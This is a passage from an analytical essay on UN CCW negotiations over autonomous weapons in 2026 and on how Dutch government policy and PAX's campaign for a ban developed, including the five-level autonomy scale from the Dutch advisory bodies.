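| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
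| Proposal in the conference papers | A new protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted mandate | An instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the bargaining. Løvold writes for Lex International, which advocates a treaty, and some of the account rests on what delegates said in the corridors. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. A clear majority backed a binding protocol by 2028, but by Thursday evening every operative part of that proposal was in square brackets, which mark wording that states disagree on.

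During the last night the majority gave up the word "protocol" and then settled for an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. Under the text at about two in the morning, the experts were still to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms. An hour and a half later "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was no longer in the text.

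The conference ended on Saturday 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but no commitment to binding rules, according to the Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). The conference president, the Swiss diplomat Julien Thöni, told AFP that "some countries" had objected to the word "negotiate", but he did not name them in *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026). The Guardian attributed the collapse to Russian objections, according to *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), and Stanciuc also wrote in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026) that Russia had blocked formal negotiations.

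The Swiss foreign ministry called the result a significant step forward, while the campaign called it a "watered-down mandate". The ICRC (2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate a binding instrument.

The new mandate goes further than the old one. In 2023 the parties asked the experts to "consider and formulate" only "a set of elements of an instrument" (United Nations, 2025). Now the experts must write the instrument itself and recommend whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. That recommendation requires consensus, so Russia or the United States could block it in 2028.

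Slijper's 2020 assessment has held up well. There was no treaty in 2021 or five years later, and he correctly identified the rule that would let one country block negotiations. Three of the five states he accused of doing as little as possible voted against the October resolution, but Australia and Britain did not, so the five were less united than he suggested. He may also have underestimated what the GGE could still agree on by consensus, since it agreed on a definition and on measures for human control that resemble PAX's own.

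Løvold concludes that states wanting binding rules will now have to pursue them elsewhere, which is the choice Slijper foresaw. But the 163 governments that voted in favour in October were supporting negotiations within the CCW, and some of them may not follow the campaign into a forum without the major powers. The new mandate also gives hesitant states a reason to wait until 2028. The experts meet again on 1 March 2027.

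## Dutch government policy and PAX's pressure for a treaty

In 2017 the Dutch government rejected fully autonomous weapons but saw no need for a treaty against them. By 2022 it supported an explicit ban, possibly in a new CCW protocol. PAX had wanted a ban all along, but on a much wider range of weapons.

Slijper's known role in this debate is small. Kayser and Denk thank him for his input in *Keeping Control* (2017), a PAX survey of European governments' positions, but Kayser, Struyk and other colleagues argued PAX's case in The Hague. Slijper has lobbied national governments, so he may have done more in private.

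### The position in 2017

Kayser and Denk found that the Dutch government divided autonomous weapons into two groups. It called a weapon "autonomous" if it attacks targets that match characteristics people set in advance and nobody can stop it after launch. The government put the Israeli Harpy in this group and wanted to judge such weapons case by case under existing law. A "fully autonomous" weapon would learn, write its own rules of conduct and choose the military objective. The government rejected these weapons but thought they were unlikely to appear for decades. It also opposed a moratorium on development because most of the technology came from civilian work such as self-driving cars. This caution was common in Europe, where only the Holy See was calling for a ban.

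The government had taken the distinction from a 2015 report by two official advisory bodies, the Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV) and the committee on public international law (CAVV). The advisers placed human control in the "wider loop", the people who decide beforehand what kind of target to attack, with which weapon, and where and when. In March 2016 the government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that the advisers considered this meaningful human control because these people make informed and conscious choices. The drones that reportedly killed soldiers near Bakhmut might have met this standard, since people chose the area and sent them there.

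PAX objected in April 2016 that the situation can change after launch. An enemy tank may drive into a village, civilians may flee towards it, or soldiers may surrender. It also asked whether the limits set in advance could cover one street or a whole country, an hour or a month, everyone in uniform or every male over 16. PAX wanted humans in control when targets are selected and attacked, and urged the Netherlands to start working on a ban instead of waiting five years to look at the matter again. It had little faith in the legal reviews that states must carry out on new weapons, since landmines and cluster munitions had passed such reviews in some countries.

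In November 2017 Struyk told a meeting in The Hague that PAX wanted a treaty to define meaningful human control and how to enforce it, according to Militaire Spectator's *Autonome wapens* (2017). She said people should always be able to recall a weapon. Frans Osinga, a professor at the Netherlands Defence Academy, replied that the technology's civilian origins ruled out a ban. He expected the technology to take another 20 to 30 years to mature.

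### The advisers call for a ban

Members of parliament also asked for new rules. In 2019 the lower house adopted a motion by Sven Koopmans of the liberal-conservative VVD, calling for a treaty on new potential weapons of mass destruction and condemning the development of autonomous weapons. In 2021 Salima Belhaj of the social-liberal D66 proposed a treaty to ban fully autonomous weapons and called for an end to Dutch investment in technology that makes them possible. A working group of Dutch engineers objected, in KIVI's *Initiative note from D66 on autonomous weapons*, that the Netherlands would then lack the knowledge to defend itself against such weapons. The group thought careful programming of targets and a veto button would work better.

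The government replied to Belhaj in July 2021 that people must always be in the wider loop, but told the Tweede Kamer that it would review its position once new advice arrived. It had asked the AIV and the CAVV in June 2020 to update their report. The ministers received the update on 8 December 2021, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de ministers van Buitenlandse Zaken en van Defensie* (2022).

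The advisers now urged the government to pursue an explicit ban on fully autonomous weapons. AIV/CAVV's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2022), the English edition of their report, argues that these weapons are already unlawful because they cannot apply the law of war by themselves. The advisers wanted a new CCW protocol to state this prohibition and to regulate semi-autonomous weapons, which they thought the Dutch armed forces needed. They used a five-level scale to separate the two groups.

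| Level | Who selects the target | Who decides to attack | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | A person | A person | Semi-autonomous |
| II | A person, from the weapon's suggestions | A person | Semi-autonomous |
| III | The weapon | A person, who must approve | Semi-autonomous |
| IV | The weapon | The weapon, unless a person aborts | Semi-autonomous |
| V | The weapon | The weapon | Fully autonomous |

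On this scale the Harpy, which attacks radars on its own, belongs at level V. But AIV/CAVV list it as semi-autonomous, a category they borrowed from a French ethics committee that reserved "fully autonomous" for weapons that guide themselves and learn. The report therefore contains two different bans. One would cover any weapon that selects and attacks targets without human intervention, which is close to what Slijper wanted in 2017. The other would cover only machines that rewrite their own instructions, and might not affect any weapon then in use.

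The advisers were more precise about control than they had been in 2015. They wrote that the people who decide to use a weapon must understand the information it processes and the place where they are sending the weapon, and that designers, buyers and commanders share responsibility for making that possible. According to the report, regulators should look at the type of target, how long the weapon operates, the size of the area, the presence of civilians, and whether the operator can follow events and step in. The report leaves open whether a person must approve each attack or only be able to block it.

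The advisers also differed from the Red Cross, and from PAX's later treaty elements, by accepting that semi-autonomous weapons may attack enemy combatants. They rejected a moratorium. About 30 countries were asking for one, but disagreed on which weapons it should cover, and it would be hard to stop civilian research that armies could use.

The advisers listed Kayser among the 18 experts they consulted, alongside officials from the defence and foreign ministries, NATO and the European Defence Agency. The report cites PAX for the point that the law of war is too general to give much guidance on new weapons, and repeats the point in its conclusions. PAX therefore supplied at least one of the report's arguments. But the advisers attributed their change of course to the growth of military investment since 2015, and they based their proposed ban on their own reading of the law.

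### The government's reply

Two days after the advice arrived, Defence Minister Kamp was still citing the 2016 position in a written exchange with Boswijk, a Christian Democrat member of parliament (Boswijk and Kamp, *Vragen van het lid Boswijk (CDA) aan de Minister van Defensie*, 2021). The next government did not reply to the advice until June 2022. In *Letter of 17 June 2022 to the House of Representatives*, Foreign Minister Hoekstra and Defence Minister Ollongren (2022) adopted the call for a ban "in full" and named a CCW protocol as one way to achieve it. They wrote that the Netherlands had long been among the countries that wanted only to clarify existing law.

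They attached several conditions. The ban must not cover the Goalkeeper or the Patriot, which they called vital to national security, and all states actively developing autonomous weapons should join. The Dutch armed forces must also remain free to study fully autonomous weapons that an enemy might use, which conflicts with Belhaj's wish to stop investing in the technology. This last condition is narrower than China's demand for a treaty that allows research and development, but it would leave a similar gap in the ban.

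Hoekstra and Ollongren accepted the advisers' criteria as a good basis for regulation, but declined to define meaningful human control because the control a weapon needs varies by situation. They also did not define "fully autonomous" exactly, warning that a broad definition would cover existing defences and one that was too narrow would have no practical effect.

In a parliamentary debate on 5 October 2022, Ollongren indicated more clearly where the government drew the line. According to the Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een commissiedebat* (2022), she said that the Netherlands had essentially no autonomous weapons, and spoke of "self-thinking" systems that went much further than the Goalkeeper and did not yet exist in that form. This comes close to the narrow ban. PAX had complained in 2016 that the government objected only to fully autonomous weapons, and its complaint still applied after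 the government agreed to prohibit them.

### Allies, deterrence and military need

Only four members of parliament attended that debate. Jasper van Dijk of the Socialist Party, who also spoke for Labour, read from an opinion article that Kayser and Jip van Dort had published in de Volkskrant that morning. Van Dort worked for PAX and had previously been a policy adviser to the Socialist Party. The article warned that armies were giving weapons more and more autonomy and that states must set limits quickly. Van Dijk asked the government to seek a treaty with willing countries such as Belgium, Switzerland, Brazil and Mexico, outside the CCW if Russia blocked it there. Belhaj wanted the Netherlands to start such a process immediately.

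Hoekstra thanked PAX and the Red Cross and said that the government wanted to reach the same goal by other means. He said a ban would make sense only if almost every country accepted it and compliance could be verified, so he would keep working through the CCW. He did not agree that autonomous weapons should never target people, arguing that the law of war already distinguishes combatants from civilians. In its letter on the Koopmans motion, the government had told the Tweede Kamer that the international conference on military AI it was planning for 2023 was not meant to take decisions outside the CCW.

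The military case for caution about a treaty was strongest for defensive weapons. Ollongren said that people react too slowly to stop a hypersonic missile, and Derk Boswijk of the Christian Democrats made the same point about swarms of drones. PAX has largely accepted this argument for fixed guns such as the Goalkeeper. The two sides disagree mainly about weapons that search for people or vehicles on land.

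Boswijk would sign a treaty only together with NATO, and the VVD's Peter Valstar wanted a promise that the Netherlands would take no position in the CCW without broad support in the alliance. Hoekstra thought the choice between NATO and the UN was almost theoretical, because the Netherlands worked with largely the same countries in both. His argument was less convincing by October 2026, when France, Germany and Italy called for negotiations and the United States voted against holding them. If the Netherlands acted only with the whole alliance, the United States would have a veto over Dutch policy.

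Hoekstra compared autonomous weapons with nuclear weapons as a deterrent, suggesting that NATO would have faced blackmail if only its opponents had had nuclear weapons. Boswijk feared that a treaty partner might suddenly withdraw and leave the Netherlands exposed. In 2016, PAX had said that the government thought mostly about how the Netherlands would use autonomous weapons and too little about what would happen if dictators or terrorists had them, or if the Netherlands were the target.

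PAX's answer is a good reason to want a treaty that binds opponents, but it does not show that the Netherlands would be safer under a treaty those opponents refused to join. Belhaj suggested pressuring such countries with sanctions and trade agreements. Valstar made verification a condition and Hoekstra agreed it was necessary, but nobody in the debate explained how inspectors could verify what a weapon's software does.

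Belhaj also asked ministers to tell parliament when Dutch forces, or allies on a joint mission, would use semi-autonomous weapons. Ollongren was sympathetic but made no firm promise.

### An operator with seconds to decide

PAX's standard and the government's differ most clearly when a person has to approve an attack very quickly. Suppose a weapon selects a target and attacks only if its operator approves within five seconds. The advisers would place it at level III and call it semi-autonomous. Slijper would call it an automated weapon if the operator's approval gave meaningful control.

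The government says the amount of human control needed depends on where the weapon is. Hoekstra and Ollongren contrast a missile flying towards a ship on the open sea with chaotic fighting in a crowded city. On the ship, the crew have already decided what the system may shoot at, and there are probably no civilians nearby. Five seconds may be enough to confirm that the radar shows a missile. In the city, an operator would have to recognise a fighter, look for bystanders and weigh the likely harm to them. The government's criteria call for more control there, but it sets no minimum time and lets designers and planners provide some of the control in advance.

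PAX rejected that last step in 2016, saying that limits set beforehand could never be enough and that a decision to kill must be a conscious choice. By that standard, careful planning could not make up for an operator in the city having no time to think. Slijper set no minimum time either, but pressing a key after five seconds looks more like the human "input" he criticised than like control.

The ship is a harder case for PAX, because the crew may not survive if they stop to deliberate. PAX's 2023 treaty elements would let the crew rely on limits set in advance, so PAX had moved towards the wider loop it criticised in 2016. It still disagreed with the government about the city, because it wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people and Hoekstra did not.

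### The Dutch role in Geneva

The Netherlands stayed in the CCW, and its disarmament ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, was chairing the GGE talks there when the group adopted its report in September 2026. A chair has to find wording that every delegation can accept, so the text does not show what his government wanted. Its limits on target types, duration and area match criteria that the Dutch government had endorsed in 2022, but Dutch advisers had drawn those criteria largely from the Red Cross and the research institute SIPRI, whose work was also available to other delegations.

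In den Bosch also attended the Review Conference that November, according to NPO Radio 1's *Worden de 'killer robots' van Palantir in toom gehouden* (2026). It is less clear what the Netherlands asked for there. It was not one of the five states that had voted against negotiations in October, nor one of the seven that proposed drafting a protocol in 2027. If it still held its 2022 position, it wanted a ban on fully autonomous weapons that would bind the major military powers but not cover the Goalkeeper and the Patriot. The conference did not settle whether there would be any binding rules. As long as the United States and Russia resist such rules, the Dutch government cannot have both the ban it adopted as its position in 2022 and the participation it considered necessary for a ban to work.
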